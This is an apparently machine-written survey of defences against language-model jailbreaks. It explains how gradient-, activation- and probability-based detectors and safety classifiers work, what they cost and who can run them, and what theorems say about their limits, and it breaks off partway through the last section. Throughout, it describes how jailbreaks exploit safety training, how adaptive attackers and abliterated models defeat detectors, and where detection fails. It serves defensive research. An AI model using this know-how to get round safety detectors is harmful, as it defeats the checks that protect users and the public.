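# Why jailbreak defences built on model internals or safety classifiers share the same limits

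## What these defences are and what each needs to see

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. This safety training comes after the model has learned from a huge body of text, and it teaches the model to refuse requests such as help with a crime. Someone who still wants the help can reframe the request until the model stops refusing.

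Developers therefore add further defences, many of which use a neural network to detect jailbreaks. These model-based defences are of two kinds. A model-internal detector scores each prompt using the gradients, activations or token probabilities of the model it guards (a table below explains these). An external safety classifier is a separate model that labels prompts, responses or whole exchanges as allowed or blocked.

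Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak formally in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of paper that organises scattered security research). An attacker starts with a harmful prompt P that a model M would refuse, and applies a transformation T to get a new prompt, P′ = T(P). The model responds with R = M(P′). The attack succeeds if Judge(R, P) is true, where Judge checks whether the response fulfils the intent of the original prompt. Judge doesn't receive P′, because the transformation may have disguised the request too well for a comparison to work. Experimenters commonly use another language model, called a grader, as Judge, so whether an attack counts as a success depends on a classifier that can make mistakes.

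### Why safety training leaves gaps

The usual explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two mechanisms. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other so that refusing becomes the less likely response. The second is "mismatched generalization". General training covers a far wider range of inputs than safety training, so the model understands some inputs that it never learned to refuse.

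Wei and colleagues built attacks on these two ideas and tried them, using only a chat window, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which newer models have long since replaced. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the prompts they evaluated, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's weaknesses). When they changed only the conflicting element in two of the attacks, the models stopped giving forbidden answers. This is decent evidence that the conflict made at least those two attacks succeed.

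This explanation of why training fails is still a hypothesis. According to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers do not yet understand well why safeguards fail against particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) revisits the second mechanism and conjectures that techniques a model withstands individually may succeed when combined.

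Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since attackers will otherwise use abilities of the model that the safeguard lacks. A small classifier in front of a large model has this weakness. A detector that reads the large model's own activations may avoid it, but then depends on the same network whose safety training has just failed. Separate detection models do not fully avoid that dependence either. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that the failures of detection models may correlate with those of the models they monitor.

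### Where a defence sits and what it reads

In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort defences by when they act. Some screen the prompt before it reaches the model, some work while the model processes it, and some check the response afterwards. When Wang and colleagues ran the same safety classifier on prompts and on responses, checking responses always added more delay because the classifier had to wait for the model to finish writing.

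Xu and colleagues use five categories, adding defences written into the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and defences that retrain the model. An earlier survey, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), has only two categories, prompt-level and model-level, and puts both gradient detectors and external classifiers in the second. The largest of these taxonomies, by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers 116 attacks and 63 defences and organises the defences around AI agents, which plan, keep memories and call tools. An agent can make a harmful tool call and then give a harmless final response, and a filter on that response would run too late to stop the call.

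The same method sometimes falls into different categories in different schemes. Wang and colleagues classify Circuit Breaker, which disrupts a model's output when its internal state turns harmful, as a defence during generation, while Xu and colleagues classify it as a form of fine-tuning. Both descriptions are fair, since developers install it by training and it acts while the model writes. Sorting defences by what they read is more useful for comparing their weaknesses.

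| Family | What it reads | What it outputs | Example | Access to the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based detector | Gradients: how a measure of the model's output would shift if its parameters or input changed slightly | A score | GradSafe | White-box |
| Activation-based detector | Activations: the numbers that the model's layers compute while processing a prompt | A score | HiddenDetect | White-box |
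| Probability-based detector | The probabilities that a model assigns to tokens (words or pieces of words) | A score | FJD, which uses the model's confidence in its first token | Output probabilities |
| External safety classifier | The text of the prompt, the response or both | A label, sometimes with a category of harm | Llama Guard | Text only |
| Defence trained into the weights | No separate reading; the model handles the prompt as usual | A refusal or a disrupted response | Circuit Breaker | Ability to retrain the model |

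White-box access lets someone read a model's weights, activations or gradients, while black-box access lets them see only the text that goes in and comes out. Xu and colleagues apply these terms to defenders as well as attackers, so a company that rents a model over the internet is usually a black-box defender of it.

The defences in the probability-based row differ in what they need to see. A perplexity filter, one of the oldest defences, measures how improbable a prompt is according to a language model, and any language model will do. Wang and colleagues computed perplexity with Llama-2-7B while guarding other models, so their filter needed nothing from the models it guarded. FJD needs the probabilities of the model it guards.

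Unlike the others, defences trained into the weights have no separate detector to tune. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs 100 direct harmful requests with disguised versions and trains the model to give each disguised version the refusal it already gives the direct one. Such training does not carry over to another model. All seven fine-tuning defences that Xu and colleagues tabulate need white-box access and are specific to one model.

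### Who needs the gradients

Yi and colleagues list gradient methods both as attacks and as defences, and the two are easy to confuse. Even if a defence needs gradients, an attacker need not have them to beat it. Three different people may want gradient access, for unrelated reasons.

The GradSafe detector computes gradients for incoming prompts, so a defender cannot run it without the model's weights.

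An attacker can use gradients to search automatically for a prompt that works. The best-known method is GCG, from 2023. Vassilev and colleagues point out that some prompts optimised on a model with public weights also work on closed models, so the attacker doesn't always need the target's gradients. Mia and colleagues add that prompts can transfer less well when the models differ in architecture or the target has strong safety training.

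Strong attacks do not need gradients either. Wang and colleagues tested two attacks on Llama-3-8B with no added defence. GCG, which uses gradients, succeeded 13% of the time with 500 rounds of optimisation. X-Teaming, which instead has a second language model converse with the target over several turns, succeeded 91% of the time. GradSafe, a detector based on gradients, did not measurably reduce X-Teaming's success rate, which was 95% with the detector on.

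Evaluators want gradients so they can test a defence's worst case. Vassilev and colleagues give this as the main reason to study white-box attacks, even though these attacks assume the attacker knows a lot. A defence that fails against a white-box evaluator may still hold against most of the public. But if a defence has been tested only with weak black-box attacks, its worst case is unknown, even if the weights are hidden.

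### Thresholds and error rates

A detector's raw output is a number, and the operator has to decide how high is too high. That cut-off is the threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the score of a prompt x as s(x; R). Here R is the reference data, the labelled examples against which some detectors compare a new prompt. The operator runs the detector over calibration data C, a collection of harmless prompts, chooses a tolerable share of false alarms α, and sets the threshold at

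τ = the (1 − α) quantile of { s(x; R) : x in C }.

With α at 1%, at most about one in a hundred calibration prompts scores above τ. Tehabsim and colleagues use 5% to compare with earlier work and 1% as the stricter setting for real deployment.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attack prompts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Researchers also often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen harmless prompt. AUROC does not depend on any threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but unreliable as a measure of security.

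Suppose a detector scores 100 harmless prompts and ten attacks. Ninety-five of the harmless prompts score 0.1 and the other five score 0.9. Eight attacks score 0.5 and two score 0.95. The eight lower-scoring attacks each outrank 95% of the harmless prompts, and the other two outrank them all, so the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. But an operator who allows 1% false alarms can flag only scores above 0.9, which catches two of the ten attacks, a TPR of 20%. Allowing 5% lowers the threshold to 0.1 and catches all ten. On a service that receives 10,000 harmless prompts for every ten attacks, that lower threshold would also flag 500 harmless prompts.

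Attack success rate is the share of attacks that end with a harmful response, according to the grader. Under the strict threshold, eight of the ten attacks get past the detector. If the guarded model itself refuses five of those, three succeed, and the attack success rate is 30%. If the model would have answered four of the ten without the detector, the detector has prevented one harmful response. Xu and colleagues would report a defence success rate of 25%, the relative fall in attack success rate from 40% to 30%.

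A useless detector can thus look effective when the guarded model refuses most attacks itself. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the perplexity filter let through 96% of attacks on average, yet the average attack success rate was only 24%. The rate was also 24% without the filter, so the refusals were all coming from the guarded model, Llama-3-8B.

A low attack success rate can also come with a very high false-positive rate. Mia and colleagues tested Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, on XSTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts. No attacks succeeded, but the classifier also blocked all 250 harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues had ranked Prompt Guard first overall in their own comparison, where it let through about 60% of attacks and had one of the lower false-positive rates on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests containing words that people associate with harm. A different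 version, threshold or way of connecting the classifier to the model could each explain the gap, and in any of these cases a buyer can predict little about a detector's behaviour from its name.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker designs an attack with the specific defence in mind, while a non-adaptive attacker tries a fixed set of known jailbreaks. The difference matters because a detector can learn to recognise the known set and still be easy to avoid for someone who knows it is there.

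Researchers use "adaptive" in different senses. Wei and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the attacker chooses the next prompt based on the model's earlier responses. Wang and colleagues likewise apply the term to attacks whose prompts change during a run, as X-Teaming's do. Neither usage requires the attacker to know anything about the detector. Vassilev and colleagues use a stricter sense, also used here, in which the attacker knows about the defence. Such an attacker may or may not have white-box access. The worst outcome for a defender is a universal jailbreak, one method that gets a model to answer most forbidden requests in a domain, because the attacker has to find it only once.

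Vassilev and colleagues remark that researchers in this field have a history of testing defences against weak attackers and publishing them, only for stronger attacks to break them. Mia and colleagues list overlapping limitations for model-internal detectors and external safety classifiers, even though the detectors read a network's internals and the classifiers read text. Both can fail on inputs unlike those their designers prepared for, and an attacker can exploit this by adapting the attack or hiding its intent. Both also depend on access, the detectors to the model's internals and the classifiers to the exchange itself. Both raise false alarms on harmless users, and the evidence for both rests largely on graders that make mistakes.

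These weaknesses may be built into the approach, or they may be faults of present designs and tests. If they are built in, a larger classifier or better calibration data will mostly move the errors from one group of prompts to another, and developers should plan for detectors that let some attacks through. If they are faults of design and testing, developers still have a good deal to fix. Wei and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, though only for the safety training methods that existed in 2023. The two verdicts on Prompt Guard lend some support to the second. A failed experiment cannot settle the question alone, because it shows only that one design, at one setting, failed against one attacker.

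## How detectors that read gradients and activations work, and who can run them

Whether those weaknesses are built in depends partly on what a detector computes. All the detectors in this family build on how a language model normally processes a prompt. The model splits a prompt x into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B, a small open model used to test most of the detectors described here, has 32 layers. Each layer gives every token a new list of numbers, called its hidden state. The last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt, and the model uses its value at the final layer to compute the probabilities of the next token. The last token's hidden state at layer ℓ is written h(x, ℓ) and contains 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B.

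Two of the detectors compare such lists by cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### GradSafe

In training, a gradient shows how to change each of a model's parameters to make a given reply more likely. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, computed gradients without changing any parameters. They conjectured that making a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request requires disrupting its safety training. If so, the gradients for harmful prompts should resemble one another on certain parameters, unlike those for harmless prompts.

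To test a prompt, the detector pairs it with the one-word reply "Sure" and computes the loss

L(x) = −log p("Sure" | x),

which is large when the model finds that reply unlikely. It then computes the gradient of L with respect to the model's parameters. That is billions of numbers, so Xie and colleagues cut each matrix of the gradient into its rows and columns, about 2.5 million slices in all, and looked for the informative ones.

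This search happens once, before deployment, and needs only four reference prompts, two harmful and two harmless. For each slice i, Xie and colleagues averaged the gradients of the harmful prompts to get a reference uᵢ. They then measured how much closer the harmful prompts lay to that reference than the harmless ones did:

gapᵢ = mean cos(gᵢ(harmful), uᵢ) − mean cos(gᵢ(harmless), uᵢ).

They kept the slices with a gap above 1. That is a demanding test. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so a slice passes only if the harmless prompts' gradients point, on average, away from the harmful reference. About 12% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns passed. The score of a new prompt is its average similarity to the references over the set S of kept slices,

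s(x) = (1/|S|) Σ cos(gᵢ(x), uᵢ), for i in S,

and the detector flags the prompt if the score exceeds 0.25.

Xie and colleagues tested the method by changing the reply paired with each prompt. They scored each version by the area under its precision-recall curve, which measures how well a detector finds harmful prompts without flagging harmless ones. A perfect score is 1. The standard reply, "Sure", scored 0.936 on XSTest. "I'm sorry" scored 0.914, but the neutral reply "I" scored only 0.687, so the reply has to be a clear acceptance or refusal.

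The most informative check ran GradSafe on Llama-2 before its safety training. GradSafe's score on XSTest fell to 0.574, compared with about 0.44 for random guessing. This is decent evidence, though from only one pair of models, that GradSafe detects traces of safety training more than harmfulness itself.

### Gradient Cuff

A model that answers at random among likely continuations may refuse a harmful prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, built a detector on this variation. They defined the refusal loss of a prompt as the probability that the model does not refuse it. To estimate this, the detector samples N replies and checks each for a stock phrase such as "I cannot":

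f(x) = 1 − (number of refusals) / N.

In the first step, the detector rejects the prompt if f(x) is below 0.5, meaning the model has refused more than half the time.

The second step is for prompts that get past the first. Hu and colleagues observed that f tends to change more steeply around harmful prompts than around harmless ones, so that a slight disturbance of the input is more likely to change how often the model refuses. A gradient measures this steepness, but the detector cannot compute it directly, because the check for stock phrases returns only yes or no. Instead it estimates the gradient by adding small random vectors to the prompt's embeddings and sampling replies again:

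g(x) = Σ uᵢ · [f(e(x) + μuᵢ) − f(e(x))] / μ, for i = 1 to P.

Here e(x) is the prompt's embeddings, each uᵢ is a random direction that the detector adds to every token's embedding, and μ is a small step, 0.02 in the experiments. The detector rejects the prompt if the length of g(x) exceeds a threshold. The operator sets that threshold so that the two steps together reject no more than a chosen share of harmless prompts, such as 5%.

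Gradient Cuff estimates gradients from repeated queries, using a technique from black-box optimisation that needs no backward pass (the computation that produces exact gradients). A customer still could not run it through a text interface, because the queries are altered embeddings, which in general correspond to no text. Hu and colleagues therefore assume white-box access. They say the method can protect a closed model if its developer deploys it.

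A customer could still run the first step, which uses only sampled replies, but its effect depends on the model. With no defence, Vicuna-7B refused 23.3% of the attack prompts. The first step alone raised this to 29.6%, and both steps together, set for 5% false alarms, raised it to 74.3%. On Llama-2-7B, whose own refusals are stronger, the rate was 69.8% with the first step and 88.3% with both. All these figures include the guarded model's own refusals, so the detector contributes less than they suggest.

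### HiddenDetect and linear probes

Later detectors mostly used activations instead of gradients. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) deals with models that take images as well as text. To choose its next token, such a model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues applied the same matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers to see how highly refusal words already scored there.

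They drew up a list of 20 tokens, starting from words that were frequent in the models' refusals and adding related ones that scored highly inside the network. The refusal vector v has a 1 for each token on the list and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. At each layer, the detector computes

F(x, ℓ) = cos(h(x, ℓ)W, v).

Jiang and colleagues needed only twelve example prompts, six harmful and six harmless, to choose the layers. They took the range where harmful prompts scored above harmless ones by a wider margin than at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, this range was layers 16 to 29. The detector scores a prompt by the area under F across the chosen layers and flags it if the score exceeds a single threshold.

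The choice of layers matters because the signal rises in the middle of the network and weakens towards the end. On a set of jailbreaks that put the harmful request into an image, the chosen layers gave an AUROC of 0.830, all layers together gave 0.640, and the remaining layers alone gave 0.502, no better than chance. Jiang and colleagues also found that jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal and delayed its peak, and that later peaks went with more successful attacks. The detector therefore gets the least signal from the prompts it most needs to catch. Its word list includes "criminal" and "deadly" as well as "sorry" and "unfortunately", so a harmless question about crime could plausibly raise the score.

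A linear probe replaces the handwritten list with a direction learned from examples. It is a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical classifiers, on the hidden state at one layer:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h(x, ℓ) + b))).

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. Tehabsim and colleagues trained such a probe on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. They chose the layer by cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the examples after training on the other four. The probe did well for such a simple method. On Llama-2, it ranked attacks above real users' harmless prompts slightly better than MTK, the more elaborate detector described next, with an average AUROC of 0.950 against 0.935. MTK scored 0.02 to 0.06 higher on the other three models.

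Other detectors put more machinery between the activations and the classifier. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, stack the hidden states of many prompts into a three-way array, indexed by prompt, token position and position within the hidden state. They approximate the array as a sum of a few simple components,

X ≈ Σ aᵣ ∘ bᵣ ∘ cᵣ,

where ∘ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the others. The lists aᵣ describe how strongly each prompt expresses each component, and a light classifier uses them to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

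Kadali and Papalexakis report similar separation across the models they tested, including base models, which have had no instruction or safety training. This may be consistent with GradSafe's poor performance on Llama-2 without that training, because GradSafe depends on the model having been trained not to say "Sure" to harmful requests. A classifier on activations can use any difference between its two sets of examples, including the peculiar style of many jailbreaks, which base models also represent. But a classifier that has learned to detect that style might miss a jailbreak written in an ordinary one.

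### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that detectors should not rely on one layer or a fixed block of layers, because the layers that best reveal a harmful prompt differ between models and even between prompts on the same model. Their detector, MTK, which had a software release in September 2026, follows a prompt through the whole network. The "manifold" in the name is the curved surface on which they suppose the hidden states lie.

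The operator first builds a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, none of them jailbreaks, and stores their hidden states at every layer. A quarter of the harmless prompts are pseudo-malicious, meaning they contain words associated with harm. When a new prompt arrives, MTK ranks all 1,600 stored prompts at each layer by their distance from it, then records the average rank of the k nearest harmless ones, with k normally 10.

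Tehabsim and colleagues rewrote this average in a form that makes its meaning clearer:

rank(x, ℓ) = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ mⱼ, for j = 1 to k,

where mⱼ is the number of harmful stored prompts that lie closer to x than its j-th nearest harmless one. Suppose k is 3 and the nearest neighbours, in order, are harmless, harmful, harmless, harmful, harmful and harmless. The harmless ones come 1st, 3rd and 6th, an average of 3.33. The formula gives the same result: the mⱼ are 0, 1 and 3, and 2 + 4/3 = 3.33. The distances themselves have dropped out, and only the order of the neighbours counts.

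Repeating this at every layer produces a list of ranks, which Zhang and colleagues call a trajectory. They expect a harmless prompt to stay among harmless neighbours throughout. A jailbreak is a harmful request presented in a way that gets the model to comply, so they expect it to begin nearer the harmful prompts and move towards the harmless ones in later layers. To tell the two apart, MTK uses an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits a dataset at random and treats a point as anomalous if only a few splits isolate it. MTK trains the forest only on harmless trajectories and sets the threshold at a quantile of their anomaly scores.

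Over ten attacks on four models, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.940 and beat all seven rival detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations. These results are strong, but they do not show that MTK works for the reason given. Tehabsim and colleagues examined one family of attacks, which combines a fixed template with a suffix found by search. On three of the four models, fewer harmful prompts ranked ahead of the nearest harmless neighbours for these attacks than for ordinary harmless prompts. The original reasoning implies that such attacks should look especially safe. MTK still scored them as much more suspicious than most harmless prompts, with AUROCs from 0.850 to 0.942, because their trajectories were unusual. So MTK measures how far a prompt departs from the usual harmless pattern, and harmless prompts can also depart from it.

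### The design they share

Zhang and colleagues describe earlier detectors of this kind as mapping each prompt to a fixed set of features and then applying a rule, a small classifier or an anomaly detector. In the notation used for thresholds above, such a detector flags x if

s(φ(x); R) > τ.

The feature map φ defines what the detector measures in the guarded model, and this definition is the same for every prompt. R is the reference data and τ is the threshold. GradSafe measures selected gradient slices and uses four reference prompts. HiddenDetect measures similarity to a word list across a range of layers, which its designers chose using 12 prompts. The probe measures one hidden state and uses 1,600 prompts. Gradient Cuff fits the pattern least well because it uses no labelled examples, only a list of refusal phrases and some harmless prompts for setting τ.

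Zhang and colleagues present MTK as a break with this design, and it does differ in using ranks. An attacker cannot take the gradient of a rank and has to optimise a substitute. In their own tests, MTK held up much better than its rivals against informed attackers. But it still turns every prompt into a list of numbers by a fixed procedure, compares the list with stored examples and applies a single cut-off. An attacker who knows the procedure knows what to imitate, and the stored examples still affect which attacks and which harmless prompts the detector flags.

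A feature map is also tied to the model it was designed for. HiddenDetect uses layers 16 to 29, which were chosen on a LLaVA model built on Vicuna-7B. Zhang et al. and Tehabsim et al. later used the same layers on text-only models. On Vicuna itself, the detector's average AUROC was 0.895 in the first study and 0.930 in the second. On Llama-3-8B, it was 0.584 and 0.591, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Choosing new layers and words might have improved those scores, so they are stronger evidence against reusing a detector unchanged than against the method itself.

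Results for GradSafe are harder to interpret because the two groups got very different scores on Vicuna. Zhang and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.380, which is worse than guessing. Tehabsim and colleagues, who had adapted GradSafe to each model's chat format, reported 0.806. The groups also used somewhat different test prompts. Whatever explains the gap, an operator who changes the guarded model has to rebuild the detector and test it again.

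The detectors also depend on how the guarded model itself treats a prompt. When Zhang and colleagues collected pseudo-malicious prompts, they left out any that the guarded model refused, because they reasoned that no detector relying on the model's internals could label a prompt harmless when the model treats it as harmful. That is sensible for an experiment, and little is lost in practice, since the model would have refused the user anyway. A more worrying case is a jailbreak that leads the model to process a harmful request just as it processes a harmless one, because a detector that reads the same network may then have nothing left to find. Whether any jailbreak can do this completely, at every layer, is an empirical question, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a future attack might.

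### What they cost to run

The five detectors differ enormously in how much they add to the work of answering a prompt.

| Detector | Extra work for each prompt | What the operator stores | Access to the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe (2024) | A forward pass with "Sure" attached, then a backward pass | Reference gradients for about 200,000 slices | Weights and gradients |
| Gradient Cuff (2024) | 10 sampled replies, and 100 more if the prompt passes the first step | A threshold and a list of refusal phrases | Embedding layer and sampled replies |
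| HiddenDetect (2025) | Conversion of about 14 hidden states into vocabulary scores | A list of 20 tokens | Hidden states at the chosen layers, and the output matrix |
| Linear probe | One weighted sum | One list of weights | Hidden state at one layer |
| MTK (2026) | Distances to 1,600 stored prompts at every layer | Hidden states of those prompts | Hidden states at every layer |

Gradient Cuff needs the most computation. With N and P both set to 10, it needs up to N(P + 1) = 110 replies to judge one prompt. Running them in parallel saves a lot of time, but Hu and colleagues still measured an average of 4.59 seconds per prompt on Vicuna-7B, compared with 0.41 seconds without the defence. Peak memory rose from 26 to 42 gigabytes.

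The detector is faster when it rejects a prompt at the first step. In one test on Llama-2, this took 0.97 seconds, compared with 0.42 for the undefended model. But only prompts that the model mostly refuses stop there, while harmless prompts nearly always go through both steps, so ordinary users wait longest. Hu and colleagues consider the trade-off inevitable, though open to improvement. They also consider it acceptable because people may be less inclined to use a service without proper safeguards.

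GradSafe generates no replies, but it does need a backward pass. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so checking a prompt takes about as much computation as reading it three times. It also takes more memory, because a backward pass needs intermediate values that a server could mostly discard if it were only generating text. The stored references are large too. Each slice in Llama-2-7B has at least 4,096 numbers, so 200,000 slices contain more than 800 million, about an eighth of the size of the model. If Xie and colleagues hadn't selected slices, they would have had to store a full gradient as large as the model.

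Activation-based detectors need far less extra computation, because the model computes its hidden states anyway while it processes the prompt. Jiang and colleagues describe HiddenDetect's overhead as minimal and give no timings, but simple arithmetic supports their description. On a model the size of Llama-2-7B, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, converting 14 hidden states into vocabulary scores takes about 1.8 billion multiplications, roughly a quarter of what the model needs to process one prompt token. MTK's bank contains about 210 million numbers at this size, and comparing a prompt with all of them takes even less computation. The probe needs only 4,096 multiplications. Zhang and colleagues timed the detectors on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and found only a few faster than MTK. They add that using only the deeper half of the layers roughly halves MTK's overhead and still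 gives good results.

These savings apply only when the detector reads the model that will answer. If an operator runs the detector on a second model, that model also has to process the whole prompt, and the operator pays for the extra computation.

### Who can run them

A company that serves its own closed model can run all five because it has the weights, controls the software that runs them, and can collect harmless prompts from its own traffic to set the threshold.

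A customer who rents that model cannot run any of them in full. Xie and colleagues, for example, could not apply GradSafe to GPT-4 because they had no access to its gradients. Some services return token probabilities along with the text, which may be enough for a probability-based detector such as FJD, but hidden states and gradients stay on the provider's machines.

The customer can instead run the detector on an open model and forward only the prompts that pass to the closed one. Xie and colleagues in effect tested GradSafe this way, using Llama-2 to label prompts from two public datasets regardless of which model the prompts were meant for. But this makes the detector an external safety classifier, since it measures how Llama-2 reacts to a prompt rather than how the closed model will react. A prompt in a form that only the larger model can interpret may produce little signal in the smaller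 one. Wei and colleagues warned about this mismatch in abilities.

It is also unclear whether white-box access gives the customer much advantage over a text-only classifier. Hu and colleagues compared Gradient Cuff with Llama Guard 2, a text classifier from Meta. On Vicuna, the two performed about equally. Llama Guard 2 stopped 77.3% of attack prompts with 4.0% false alarms, and Gradient Cuff stopped 74.3% with 3.4%. On Llama-2, Gradient Cuff did much better, stopping 88.3% against 76.0%, with fewer false alarms. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each prompt was safe. It did slightly better than GradSafe on XSTest but worse on ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts. White-box access seems to help in some settings, but the evidence does not show that a customer without it is always worse protected.

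Other text-only methods also have drawbacks. SmoothLLM sends the model many slightly garbled copies of a prompt and combines the replies. In tests by Hu and colleagues, it took nearly as long as Gradient Cuff and stopped only 41.3% of attacks on Vicuna. It also harmed ordinary use more than Gradient Cuff did. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Vicuna answered 30% of the questions correctly with SmoothLLM and 46% with Gradient Cuff.

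Anyone who downloads open weights has full access to the model's gradients and activations. A company that hosts an open model for the public is in the same position as the provider of a closed one, and these detectors suit it well. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can also run any of the detectors, but they don't have to, and they can delete a detector because it is separate software.

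They can also weaken the model's own refusals. Kadali and Papalexakis call a model "abliterated" when someone has removed or disabled its safety components. They tested a defence that skips the layers whose activations most resemble those of known jailbreaks. On an abliterated version of Llama-3.1-8B, it blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and left the model's behaviour intact on 94% of harmless prompts.

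This result is scientifically interesting because it suggests that a recognisable trace of a jailbreak survives the removal of safety training. Kadali and Papalexakis chose an abliterated model, one with its refusals removed, so that built-in refusals would not blur the result. The method offers little protection against the model's owner, since someone who has just removed the refusals is unlikely to install code that restores them. Model-internal detectors can protect a service controlled by someone other than the attacker, but not weights that the attacker already has.

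For a provider, compute is no longer much of an objection to white-box detection. Gradient Cuff needs 110 replies and GradSafe needs a backward pass, but both are 2024 designs, and a probe needs neither. It can score the prompt before the model starts its reply, with negligible extra compute, and Anthropic uses probes in its production system.

Outside customers cannot run a probe, however little it costs, because it needs the hidden state of the model that answers and they receive only text. The provider could run the probe and return its score with each reply, which would let customers set thresholds to suit their own users. They would still depend on the provider's choice of layer and training examples, and they could not retrain the probe when it missed an attack or kept flagging their harmless prompts.

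## What mathematical arguments show about filters and detectors

A mathematical proof could show that every detector of a certain kind must fail, however well it is designed, which a single failed experiment cannot do. Researchers have made several such arguments. Most are theorems, and one is an informal argument about geometry. Each depends on assumptions that a real detector might not meet.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

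The earliest of these results concerns image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Classifiers that resist such changes are hard to build, so many researchers tried to detect and reject altered images instead. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that building such a detector is not much easier than building a resistant classifier.

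Tramèr showed how to turn any detector that is robust at distance ε into an ordinary classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input, which an ordinary classifier can't do. The proof assumes a way to measure distance between inputs and an attacker who can change an image x by at most ε. A detector is robust at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered image within ε of x.

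The new classifier receives an altered image x̂ and runs the detector on it. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses that label. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that image, x′. Such an image always exists, because the original x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The label is also correct, because

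d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

and within ε of x the detector never accepts an image and mislabels it. Coding theorists use the same reasoning to show that a code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The classifier is useless in practice because no computer could search through all those images. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites evidence that data limits robustness more than computing power does. A remarkably robust detector should therefore be about as surprising as a remarkably robust classifier.

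Tramèr used this as a sanity check on 14 published detectors. In 12 cases, the claimed results implied a classifier far better than any in existence. One detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% on small photographs against changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Such claims arose mainly because most of the designers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. On the same photographs, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and one detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% against changes up to twice that size.

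None of this makes detection impossible. If someone built a robust classifier, a robust (though slow) detector would follow, as Tramèr also proved.

The theorem is only an analogy for jailbreaks. Its proof works with any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including edit distance, which is the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. But edit distance has little to do with meaning. Changing one word can make a harmful question harmless, while translating the question changes nearly every character and leaves it just as harmful. An attacker can also rewrite the request completely, so no ε limits how much they change.

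Images have a milder version of this problem. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), from a course at MIT, points out that stickers on a stop sign exceed any plausible ε without changing what the sign means. But with no limit at all, an attacker could repaint it as a different sign. The notes describe a method from Goldwasser and colleagues (2020) that lets the attacker submit anything and the defender decline to answer. The defender declines when two rules that both fit its training data disagree about the new input. The method's guarantee holds only if the correct rule belongs to a known class of fairly simple rules. Nobody has such a class for "harmful request", and a filter raises a false alarm each time it declines a harmless prompt.

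### What a filter can tell from text alone

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues asked if a filter can tell whether a text is forbidden by examining only the text. Their arguments don't rely on a measure of distance between inputs, so they apply directly to language.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with programs, which language models both read and write. According to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that blocked all malicious programs and no others would have to make such a decision for every program. But the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so, as they acknowledge, it does not strictly apply to real ones. They point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the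 problem is still hard in practice. Even so, virus scanners are useful despite the lack of a general solution.

Their next theorem does hold for texts of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

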